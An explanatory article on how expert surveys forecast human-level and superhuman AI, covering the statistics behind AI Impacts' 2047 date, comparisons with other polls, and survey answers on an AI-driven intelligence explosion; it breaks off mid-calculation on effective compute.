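Each respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave three numbers about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, not a complete forecast. The published date of 2047 comes from a calculation on 1,714 of these sets of three. The calculation requires several choices, some of which hardly affect the date while others move it by decades.

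Some respondents gave years and others gave probabilities, and "in 20 years" can't be averaged directly with "30%". If each person's three answers are turned into a curve with a probability for every year, the curves can be combined. Curves also allow comparison between survey rounds, since "within ten years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 round and by 2033 in the 2023 round.

### From three answers to a curve

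Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data. If someone had typed 2033 instead of a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10. Across all the questions about dates, they removed 555 answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates, because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later.

Each remaining answer consists of three pairs, (*t*₁, *p*₁), (*t*₂, *p*₂) and (*t*₃, *p*₃), where *t* is a number of years after the survey and *p* is the probability that HLMI exists by then. To each set of three, the team fitted a *gamma distribution*, a standard family of curves for waiting times:

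*F*(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *x*^(*k* − 1) e^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*

*F*(*t*) is the probability that the event has happened within *t* years, *x* is the variable of integration, and e is about 2.718. The *shape*, *k*, controls whether the probability builds up slowly at first or climbs fastest at the start. The *scale*, *θ*, is a number of years that stretches or squeezes the curve. Γ(*k*) is the same integral taken to infinity, and dividing by it makes every gamma curve climb toward 100%.

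For each person, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

(*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

Suppose a respondent expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, lists these as the median answers among people who gave years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 fits them well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those three dates.

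The team then averaged the curves. If *N* is the number of respondents and *F*ᵢ is the curve of respondent *i*, the aggregate forecast is

*A*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*, where the last curve, *F*ₙ, belongs to respondent *N*.

The combined forecast, *A*(*t*), is the average of the probabilities respondents give for the event happening by year *t*. The headline date is the time *T* at which *A*(*T*) = 50%. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 survey, *T* was about 24 years away.

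The 2047 date that Sarma and colleagues call "the median" is the median of the averaged curve, not the date given by the median respondent.

### Averaging curves or taking the middle date

Panelists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) each gave a year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the median, 2050.

Three invented respondents show how the methods differ. Each has an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with *k* = 1:

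*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the person's probability that the event has happened within *t* years, and *m* is their median, the number of years at which *P*(*t*) reaches 50%. The three medians are 10, 30 and 100 years.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early respondent | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Middle respondent | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Late respondent | 15 | 100 | 332 |
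| Average of the three curves | 3.3 | 28 | 181 |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 28 years. The median of the three medians is 30 years, and their mean is about 47. The averaged curve reaches 50% slightly earlier than the middle respondent's curve because, at year 30, the early respondent's curve is at 87.5%, the middle one is at 50% and the late one is at 19%, for an average of 52%.

The real answers show the same small difference. Among people who gave years for HLMI, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 17 years, while the median answer was 20 years. Among people who gave probabilities, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 34 years, while the median answer for 40 years was 50%.

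The gap between the methods is much larger at 90%. In the example, the averaged curve reaches 90% after about 181 years, while the middle respondent reaches it after about 100. By year 100, the early and middle respondents have little doubt left, but the late respondent is still at 50%, so the average is only 80%. Nearly all of the rise after that has to come from the late respondent.

Exponential curves are wide to begin with, so a clearer example is three people who are each practically certain of a different date, one 10 years away, another 30 and another 100. Their averaged curve jumps to 33% at year 10, to 67% at year 30 and to 100% at year 100. It looks like the forecast of someone who has no idea whether the event is ten years away or a hundred, even though none of the three has any real doubt. Three unsure people who had each drawn that same curve would produce an identical average.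 A wide aggregate curve can therefore come from disagreement among confident people, from uncertainty that everybody shares, or from a mixture, and you can't tell which from the curve alone.

The shaded band around the published curve shows how precisely the survey has measured the average. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes how AI Impacts' team computed it in 2016. They drew 10,000 random samples from the respondents, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the average each time. With 1,714 respondents the band is narrow, and it would be narrow even if they disagreed wildly. Adamczewski calculates that a band holding the central 95% of individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

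Taking the mean of people's dates is the one method that almost nobody defends. Respondents can't name a date before the survey, so extreme answers can only pull the mean later. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any year up to 5000, and for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median answer was 2040 while the mean was 2081. In the 2023 AI Impacts data, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years. AI Impacts had recorded "never" as 100 million years, and four such answers among 875 people would be enough to produce a mean that high.

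Medians have their own drawback when a question has several possible outcomes, because they may not add up to 100%. On AI Impacts' question about the long-run effect of HLMI, the medians for the five outcomes add up to 75%, while the means add up to 100%. LEAP also uses averages for its similar question about what past technologies AI will be comparable to by 2040.

### What the gamma curve gets wrong

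A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found most of the fits acceptable but more than 15% extremely poor. In the poor fits, the curve tends to match two answers and miss the third, which is always the one at 10% or 90%.

The problem comes partly from the sum of squares, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, though it changes little near 50% and is the difference between a small doubt and almost none near 99%. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski prefers *log loss*, a measure of error that penalizes mistakes near 0% and 100% much more heavily.

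The curves also have to supply probabilities for years that weren't on the form. This matters less for HLMI, because the form went up to 40 years and the averaged curve reaches 50% at 24. It matters more for full automation of labor, because the published date is far beyond the 50 years the form covered. The median answers from people who gave probabilities were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through the last two of those points reaches 50% after about 160 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times, reaches 50% after about 230 years when drawn through the same two points. Both curves are within one percentage point of the 0% answer at 10 years, so the median answers give no reason to prefer either curve.

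An answer of "never" causes trouble for a similar reason. If the late respondent in the worked example had answered "never", the averaged curve would reach 50% after 37 years instead of 28. It could not rise above 67%, so it would have no 90% date. The median of the medians would still be 30 years.

AI Impacts kept answers of "never" but replaced them with numbers. In 2022 it used the largest number of years that anyone else had given, and in 2023 it used 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the results were insensitive to the exact value. This is only partly reassuring, because any enormous number has the same effect on a gamma curve. If someone answers "never" for all three probabilities, their curve stays near zero over any period of practical interest, which represents their opinion fairly. But someone might expect a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 50,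 and think the probability will never reach 90%. A gamma curve through the first two answers passes 99% within three centuries, so the fit represents a person with serious doubts as nearly certain, whether "never" is replaced with 100 million years or 200 million.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report on their 2019 survey, and warn readers about the far ends of its curves.

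### How far the date moves

Adamczewski refitted the 2023 answers with other standard families of curves and with log loss instead of squared error. He also tried "flexible" curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three points. His method for making them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves with the rest of his code. None of these changes affected the aggregate much, and Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why, given how bad some of the individual fits were.

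For HLMI, at least, the shape of the curve seems to matter little. Part of the reason may be that half the sample stated their own 50% year, so it didn't have to be estimated from a curve. Also, when 1,714 curves are averaged, moving one person's 50% date matters only if it changes their probability around the year when the average reaches 50%.

Other technical choices have shifted the date by a few years at most. The HLMI date from the 2022 survey moved from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning. Instead of averaging the curves, Zhang and colleagues took the median of everyone's *k* and the median of everyone's *θ* and drew one curve from the two. They chose this method partly because earlier research had found it more accurate and partly because outliers affect it less. In the worked example, it would return the middle respondent's curve exactly. When they applied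 it to the 2016 survey, the HLMI date moved from 2061 to 2058. On their own 2019 data, it gave a steeper curve than averaging did, but the 50% dates were very close.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey about five levels of AI-driven change, also pooled gamma curves by a median method. It lists the medians, means and pooled results side by side, so readers can see the effect of pooling.

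Some forecasting researchers recommend a different average, the *geometric mean of odds*, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely moves, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski had to cap extreme probabilities before he could apply this method to the survey, because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero can make the whole result zero. With caps at roughly 10% and 90%, it gave about the same curve as ordinary averaging. Ordinary averaging therefore amounts to distrusting any forecast below about 10% or above about 90%, which he considers a lot of distrust.

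Adamczewski settled on the median, taking the middle probability among all the curves for each year. When he treats the HLMI and full automation questions separately, this gives 50% dates very close to the published ones. The large shift in his headline result comes from combining the two questions.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
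| Full automation of labor, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the old method gives 2110 for full automation, six years before the published date of 2116.)

Pooling the HLMI and full automation questions with equal weight puts the 50% date 26 years later than the HLMI question alone. Adamczewski argues for pooling them because they describe what is logically the same event, and because publishing two dates lets people choose between them. Among 20 articles citing the survey's preprint, he found seven that quoted either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

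A skeptic could object that people asked about HLMI and people asked about full automation probably had different things in mind, in which case 2073 doesn't answer the question either group was asked. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already merges answers from people who gave years with answers from people who gave probabilities. That is a reasonable point, but those respondents all read the same description of HLMI. It seems safer to quote the dates for HLMI and full automation separately.

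AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the new analysis and invites others to use the code. The older analysis depended on files that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts plans to use the new code for later rounds, so a future headline date could differ from 2047 partly because the method has changed.

Adamczewski would prefer that nobody quote a single year. He summarizes the forecast as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The later date depends heavily on taking the median, and he rates his confidence that this improves on averaging as "very low". His pooled data include the much later answers about full automation, yet his 80% date is seven years earlier than the 80% date that averaging gives for HLMI alone.

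## When researchers expect human-level and superhuman AI

Researchers' forecast dates for human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. In the table, "even odds" means the year by which researchers give the event a 50% chance, and the other years are listed with their percentages.

| Survey | Event | Earlier date | Even odds | Later date |
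|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 (10%) | 2040 | 2075 (90%) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2025 (10%) | 2061 | – |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Machines beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | – | 2060 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | As in 2016 | 2029 (10%) | 2060 | – |
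| AI Impacts, 2023 | As in 2016 | 2027 (10%) | 2047 | 2110 (80%) |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Machines could take over more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2030 (25%) | 2033 | – |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |

The dates in the last row apply only if the panelists do come to agree before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

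### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom asked for years rather than probabilities and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. One group strongly influenced their overall date of 2040. Visitors to the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) made up 72 of the 170 respondents, and their median was 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050.

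| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conference | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Hundred top researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

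Twenty-eight people, about one in six, ticked "never" for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, so 2075 is probably too early as the 90% date for the whole sample. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date.

The last two columns come from a separate question, for which respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and estimated the probability that a machine would soon greatly surpass "the performance of every human in most professions". Müller and Bostrom summarize the answers by saying that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This summary fits the AGI conference respondents, whose median estimate was 90%, but the top researchers' median was 50%, so as a group they leaned neither way.

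Earlier polls of people who had chosen to attend a meeting about advanced AI gave similar dates. Sandberg and Bostrom got a median of 2050 for human-level AI from 35 people at a 2011 conference, and the AGI-09 attendees put Nobel-quality research by a machine at 2045. A more mixed audience was far more doubtful at a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, which marked fifty years since a famous AI conference there. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

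### From 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts raised the threshold to every task in 2016, and the 2019 survey lowered it to 90% of economically relevant tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives a date of 2060 for the 2019 survey, two years later than for the 2016 survey under the same analysis, even though an easier target should have an earlier date.

Researchers may have become more pessimistic in those three years, or they may have paid little attention to the definition. Zhang and colleagues put the original question again to everyone who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. That group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, which slightly supports the idea that researchers had become more pessimistic, but a change of that size in so small a group could be chance.

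Researchers in the main 2019 sample were more optimistic about particular achievements than those surveyed in 2016. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had given the same odds for 2059. Researchers can evidently become much more optimistic about one area without changing their forecast for when AI will match humans at everything.

In 2022 the forecast date for HLMI was still 2060, which was 38 years away. The 2016 forecast had been 2061, then 45 years away. Forecasts should follow roughly this pattern when progress matches what forecasters expected.

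The 2023 round, about fifteen months later, gave 2047. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT was released and two widely signed letters warned about the dangers of AI. Grace and colleagues mention these events as background, but they didn't test whether respondents were reacting to the new systems or to the public alarm about them.

The date for a 10% chance moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, while the date for a 50% chance moved thirteen years earlier. But the wait for each shrank by roughly two-fifths, from seven years to four for a 10% chance and from 38 years to 24 for a 50% chance. The date for full automation of labor is now 2116, and that wait shrank by about a third.

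Forecasts for individual tasks moved less. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the even-odds year moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Most of the tasks had already been forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had little room to move earlier.

The comparison with 2016 is stranger, because researchers in the newer surveys predicted later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about then. This is partly an artifact of the survey method, since AI Impacts kept every task on the list even if AI had already done it, and a question about how many years away something is can't produce a date before the survey.

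AI Impacts publishes averaged curves rather than dates for a 90% chance of HLMI, but half of its 2023 respondents gave their answers as years, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. The 2023 group's median answers work out at 2028 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2043 for 50% and 2073 for 90%. Ten years earlier, the top researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll had given 2024, 2050 and 2070 for a much easier event.

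### LEAP's experts and the safety leaders

The spring 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most recent large source of dates forecast by experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Allowing for the possibility that agreement never happens, LEAP's medians imply a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

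LEAP's date for AGI is ten years later than the date conference authors gave for HLMI in 2023. This is odd because LEAP's AGI is in most ways easier to achieve, as it excludes physical work and can cost more than human labor.

Much of this difference is probably due to the wait for a majority of panelists to agree, and some may be due to the panel's mix of professions. The later date is not a sign that experts expect slower AI progress than they did in 2023.

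LEAP has one measure of how its members' views have changed, and it points in the opposite direction. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists judged how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Individual views moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

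People who lead work on AI safety expect human-level AI much sooner. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, answered a poll beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Among the 48 who answered an optional question about a 25% chance, the median was 2030. The latest date anyone gave for a 50% chance was 2045, earlier than both LEAP's median and the 2047 figure from AI Impacts.

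The Summit's definition of AGI doesn't explain why its dates are so early. It counts manual jobs as well as desk jobs, and it closely follows AI Impacts' wording for full automation of labor, including the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The main difference is that it requires only 90% of jobs to be automatable. The last 10% may well be the hardest, but they would have to be extraordinarily hard to account for most of the gap between the Summit's 2033 and AI Impacts' 2116. One attendee wrote that their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer work. LEAP's question covers only non-physical work, so the Summit and LEAP groups are even further apart than their dates show.

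Much of the difference probably comes from who attended. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and the organizers invited only people who had chosen that career. The attendees may still be right, and they have probably thought about the question far longer than most conference authors. But 59 people selected this way don't represent AI researchers in general.

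Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power also put AGI in the 2030s, and that some leaders of the top AI companies expected it within one to four years. They regard the shift toward earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. But the methods may be less independent than they suggest, since the people who build the models, trade on the markets and attend such summits read much of the same material.

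### Surveys since the spring of 2026

LEAP's next two rounds were about other subjects. The ninth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on new models. The tenth, which ran from June 16 to July 7, covered the benefits of AI and produced no new date for AGI.

The tenth round gives some idea of what panelists imagine when they think about very capable AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists assumed rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast economic growth in advanced economies in 2050. The median expert forecast 5% a year, compared with about 2% in recent decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Either rate would be historic, but someone who expected machines to do nearly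 all work better and more cheaply than people by 2050 would probably have forecast faster growth. The answers therefore fit the panel's median date for AGI, which is the middle of the century.

Other surveys published in 2026 cover attitudes more than dates. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the University College London team's full account of its poll of more than 4,000 researchers, describes a study designed to measure attitudes. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, a view consistent with almost any forecast date.

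The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* looked ahead to 2035, but its respondents were foreign policy specialists. They agreed that the future of the most advanced AI is highly uncertain and that governments are failing to keep up with it.

### Whether scaling current methods is enough

Respondents to a survey from early 2025 seem more skeptical than those in any of these. The survey of 475 people appears in AAAI (2025), a presidential panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that also includes chapters by 24 researchers. When asked how likely it is that scaling up current AI approaches will lead to AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked at companies, so the people closest to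 the largest models were again a small minority.

News reports misstated this result in two ways. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed it to language models, though the question covered all current approaches. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* said "a panel of hundreds" believed the field was going about AGI the wrong way. The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents. Researchers can also doubt that scale is enough without thinking the path is wrong. They might believe that today's models need one more invention, such as a way to keep learning after training, and that everything built so far will still be useful.

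The 76% is compatible with the dates from LEAP, AI Impacts and even the Summit, because the question also wasn't about time. Someone would answer "unlikely" whether they expect that invention in 2028 and AGI in 2032 or expect neither this century.

Models have advanced a great deal since then, including in areas where the panel saw fundamental weaknesses. The Decoder lists long-term planning first among these. METR, an organization that tests AI, provides a rough measure of it: the length of software task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When LEAP's spring 2026 round opened on April 20, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

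In the same round, LEAP's median expert gave even odds of AI reaching eight-hour tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, and the best result had doubled during the three weeks of the survey. Unless progress slowed sharply, the experts' date already looked late before the round closed.

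AI has made equally clear progress in computer security. Dawn Song wrote in a comment published in July 2026 that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. The comment was published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies.

It is hard to say whether these gains prove the 76% wrong. Developers have used more computing power, but they have also changed how they train models to reason and to work as agents. Skeptics can call these changes new approaches and optimists can call them scaling, so both can claim to be right unless a future survey defines "current approaches." Many readers took the result to mean that today's systems are close to their limits, and the gains do weaken the case for that.

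### How little the surveys ask about superhuman AI

Nearly all of these dates are for what people call human-level AI, but some of the definitions require more than any one person can do. HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, would outdo surgeons, plumbers, novelists and tax lawyers at all of their jobs. LEAP's AGI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk occupation. Most people would consider either one superhuman, so the 2047 and 2050 dates already include part of the step to superhuman AI.

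AI Impacts, like Müller and Bostrom, asks how likely superhuman AI is to follow within a given time after HLMI. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would exist within thirty. In 2016 the figures were 10% and 50%. The forecast date for HLMI moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, but these medians stayed the same.

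AI Impacts explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that did everything slightly better than people at a thousandth of the cost would count. Müller and Bostrom's question was about performance alone. Both surveys asked about the thirty years after HLMI, but they define HLMI differently, so the drop from 75% to 60% isn't evidence that researchers became more doubtful.

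Neither survey asked for a year. The answers can be combined into a rough minimum, however. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and superintelligence then has a 60% chance of following within thirty years, the chance of superintelligence by 2077 is at least

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

The true figure would be higher, because HLMI might arrive after 2047 and superintelligence might follow it quickly. The same calculation with Müller and Bostrom's medians gives at least 37.5% by 2070. Both results assume that the delay doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. But a respondent who thinks an early HLMI would come from a sudden breakthrough might expect a much shorter delay in that case, so a survey would have to ask directly when superintelligence will arrive to get a proper date.

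LEAP's spring 2026 round came closest to the subject with the top level of Silver's scale, an impact comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that AI's impact will reach that level by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. Superintelligence would be an obvious way to reach it, but the question is about effects on society, and a superintelligence built in 2039 might not have had many by 2040.

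The most direct statements about superintelligence come from national security practitioners and policymakers, not AI researchers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterward. They may know a good deal about what AI does in their own work, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly the technology will improve.

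People inside the AI companies do have such knowledge, and several have said publicly that superhuman AI is near. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Shengjia Zhao says the leading labs will soon have AI that outdoes the most capable humans by nearly any measure of intelligence. The statement itself gives no date, and its 1,171 signatures don't show how many employees agree with Zhao or how many declined to sign.

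*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research and possibly starting a runaway loop. "As soon as" refers to the early end of a forecast, while a survey's headline date refers to the middle. On the averaged curve from 2023, HLMI already had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so these experts and the surveyed researchers are less than twenty years apart. The gap is still considerable, because superintelligence by 2027 would require both an early HLMI and almost no delay after it, and the median researcher in 2023 gave only a 10% chance to a delay of two years or less.

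## Survey answers on whether AI will speed up its own development

How soon superintelligence follows human-level AI depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development. An intelligence explosion is hard to ask about in a survey because it is a chain of events. Survey designers have to decide which event to measure from, whether to ask about progress in AI or in all technology, and how big a speed-up counts. The AI Impacts surveys, which have asked about an explosion since 2016, and a small pilot study from 2025 differ on all three points.

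### Three versions of the question

AI Impacts wrote three questions about an intelligence explosion. In its 2023 survey, 879 people, a little under a third of the respondents, each answered one of the three.

The 299 people in the first group judged the argument that once AI systems do "nearly all research and development", AI's improvements to itself could make technology advance more than ten times faster in less than five years. They rated the chance that this argument is "broadly correct" by choosing one of five bands, from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)".

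The other two groups had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. One group of 298 people estimated the chance that, within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence. The other group of 282 people estimated the chance that there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the same two periods.

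| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technology advances dramatically faster within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

None of these medians changed between 2022 and 2023, although the HLMI date did, so researchers' expectations about what will follow HLMI apparently stayed the same. Rounding could hide small shifts, though, because someone whose estimate fell from 22% to 18% would probably have typed 20% both times.

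The two years start when HLMI is feasible, not when people adopt it. This may explain why the chance within that time is only 20%, even though the machines could do every research job. Companies and laboratories might take more than two years to put HLMI to use, and running a drug trial or building a chip factory takes time even if machines are in charge.

It is harder to see why respondents thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than machines vastly better than people. The last question also counts machines that are only "vastly cheaper" than human workers, and a decade at ten times today's pace would bring a century's worth of progress, so the speed-up should nearly always produce such machines unless it came near the end of the thirty years. The answers do make sense in the short run, because millions of machines no better than a good scientist could still speed up science.

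### What the 53% hides

In 2023, 53% of respondents put the argument's chance of being right at about even or better, and 71% put it at about even or worse. Both figures include the 24% who chose the middle band.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
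| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

More respondents doubted the argument than believed it, by 47% to 29%. Setting each answer to the middle of its band gives an average of about 44%. The median answer was "about even", but it would have been "unlikely" if about ten of the 299 respondents had chosen "unlikely" instead of "about even". The 53% who gave the argument about even odds or better has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, so the survey isn't enough to conclude that a majority of the field would do the same.

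For 2016 and 2022, Grace and colleagues show the distribution in a bar chart without exact figures. They write in the caption that a majority chose "about even" or better in every round. The chart's labels pair the words with the wrong numbers, such as "quite likely" with 0–20%, so anyone who goes by the percentages will read the results backwards. The middle band is the same in either order, so the mistake doesn't affect the medians.

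The caption also describes the answers as forecasts of a tenfold speed-up within five years of HLMI, but the question didn't mention HLMI and asked about an argument rather than an event. Respondents could find the argument sound and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research, or agree that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster without expecting it to. They could also call the argument "broadly correct" because they accept that AI would speed up research, even if they think tenfold is too much.

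People who estimated the speed-up directly seem to have been more doubtful. Their median estimates were 20% at two years and 80% at thirty, and a straight line between them gives 26% at five years. A curve that rises faster at first might give 35%, which is still below the middle band. The comparison is rough because the two questions measure time from different events, but softer wording probably explains part of the difference. Grace and colleagues' conclusion that the median participant did not expect an explosion overall, but gave it substantial credence, is a better summary than the 53%.

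### When AI could do an AI researcher's job

The self-improvement loop depends on AI doing AI research. Grace and colleagues chart the year by which respondents see a 50% chance that the job of AI researcher will be automated, but don't give the number. It falls between the corresponding years for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation of labor (2116).

Among people who answered in years, this date came about 22 years closer between 2022 and 2023 (95% interval 9 to 35 years), while the HLMI date came about 12 years closer. Between 2016 and 2023, the date for "AI researcher" moved earlier, while the dates for the other three named occupations (truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson) moved later.

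An intelligence explosion could begin before AI can do all of AI research, and the survey asked about some narrower tasks that are part of that work. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune an open language model without help by 2028. They put two harder tasks more than ten years away: replicating a published machine learning study, and running a new study and writing it up.

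How much automated researchers would speed up AI progress depends on what else that progress needs. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade if one input had been halved. The inputs were researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding and improvements in algorithms. Respondents thought AI would have advanced least if the cost of computing had fallen only half as much.

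This counts somewhat against a fast intelligence explosion. Millions of automated researchers would greatly increase research effort, but they would still have to wait for chips and power plants to be built. But they would also produce better algorithms, which need less computing for the same result. The answers are weak evidence either way, because so many respondents wrote 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect those respondents misunderstood the question.

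### Six years of progress in two

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked about AI progress alone. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

The study measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If developers train a new model with twice the computing power, and their algorithms need half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. No single test can compare models as far apart as those of 2018 and 2024, so the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge each model's economic value.

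Because this kind of progress multiplies from year to year, tripling its pace is a much taller order than it sounds. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the recent growth in computing power for the largest models at about 5-fold a year, and they cite estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year. Together these rates make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. Six years of such growth come to

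15⁶ ≈ 11.4 million.

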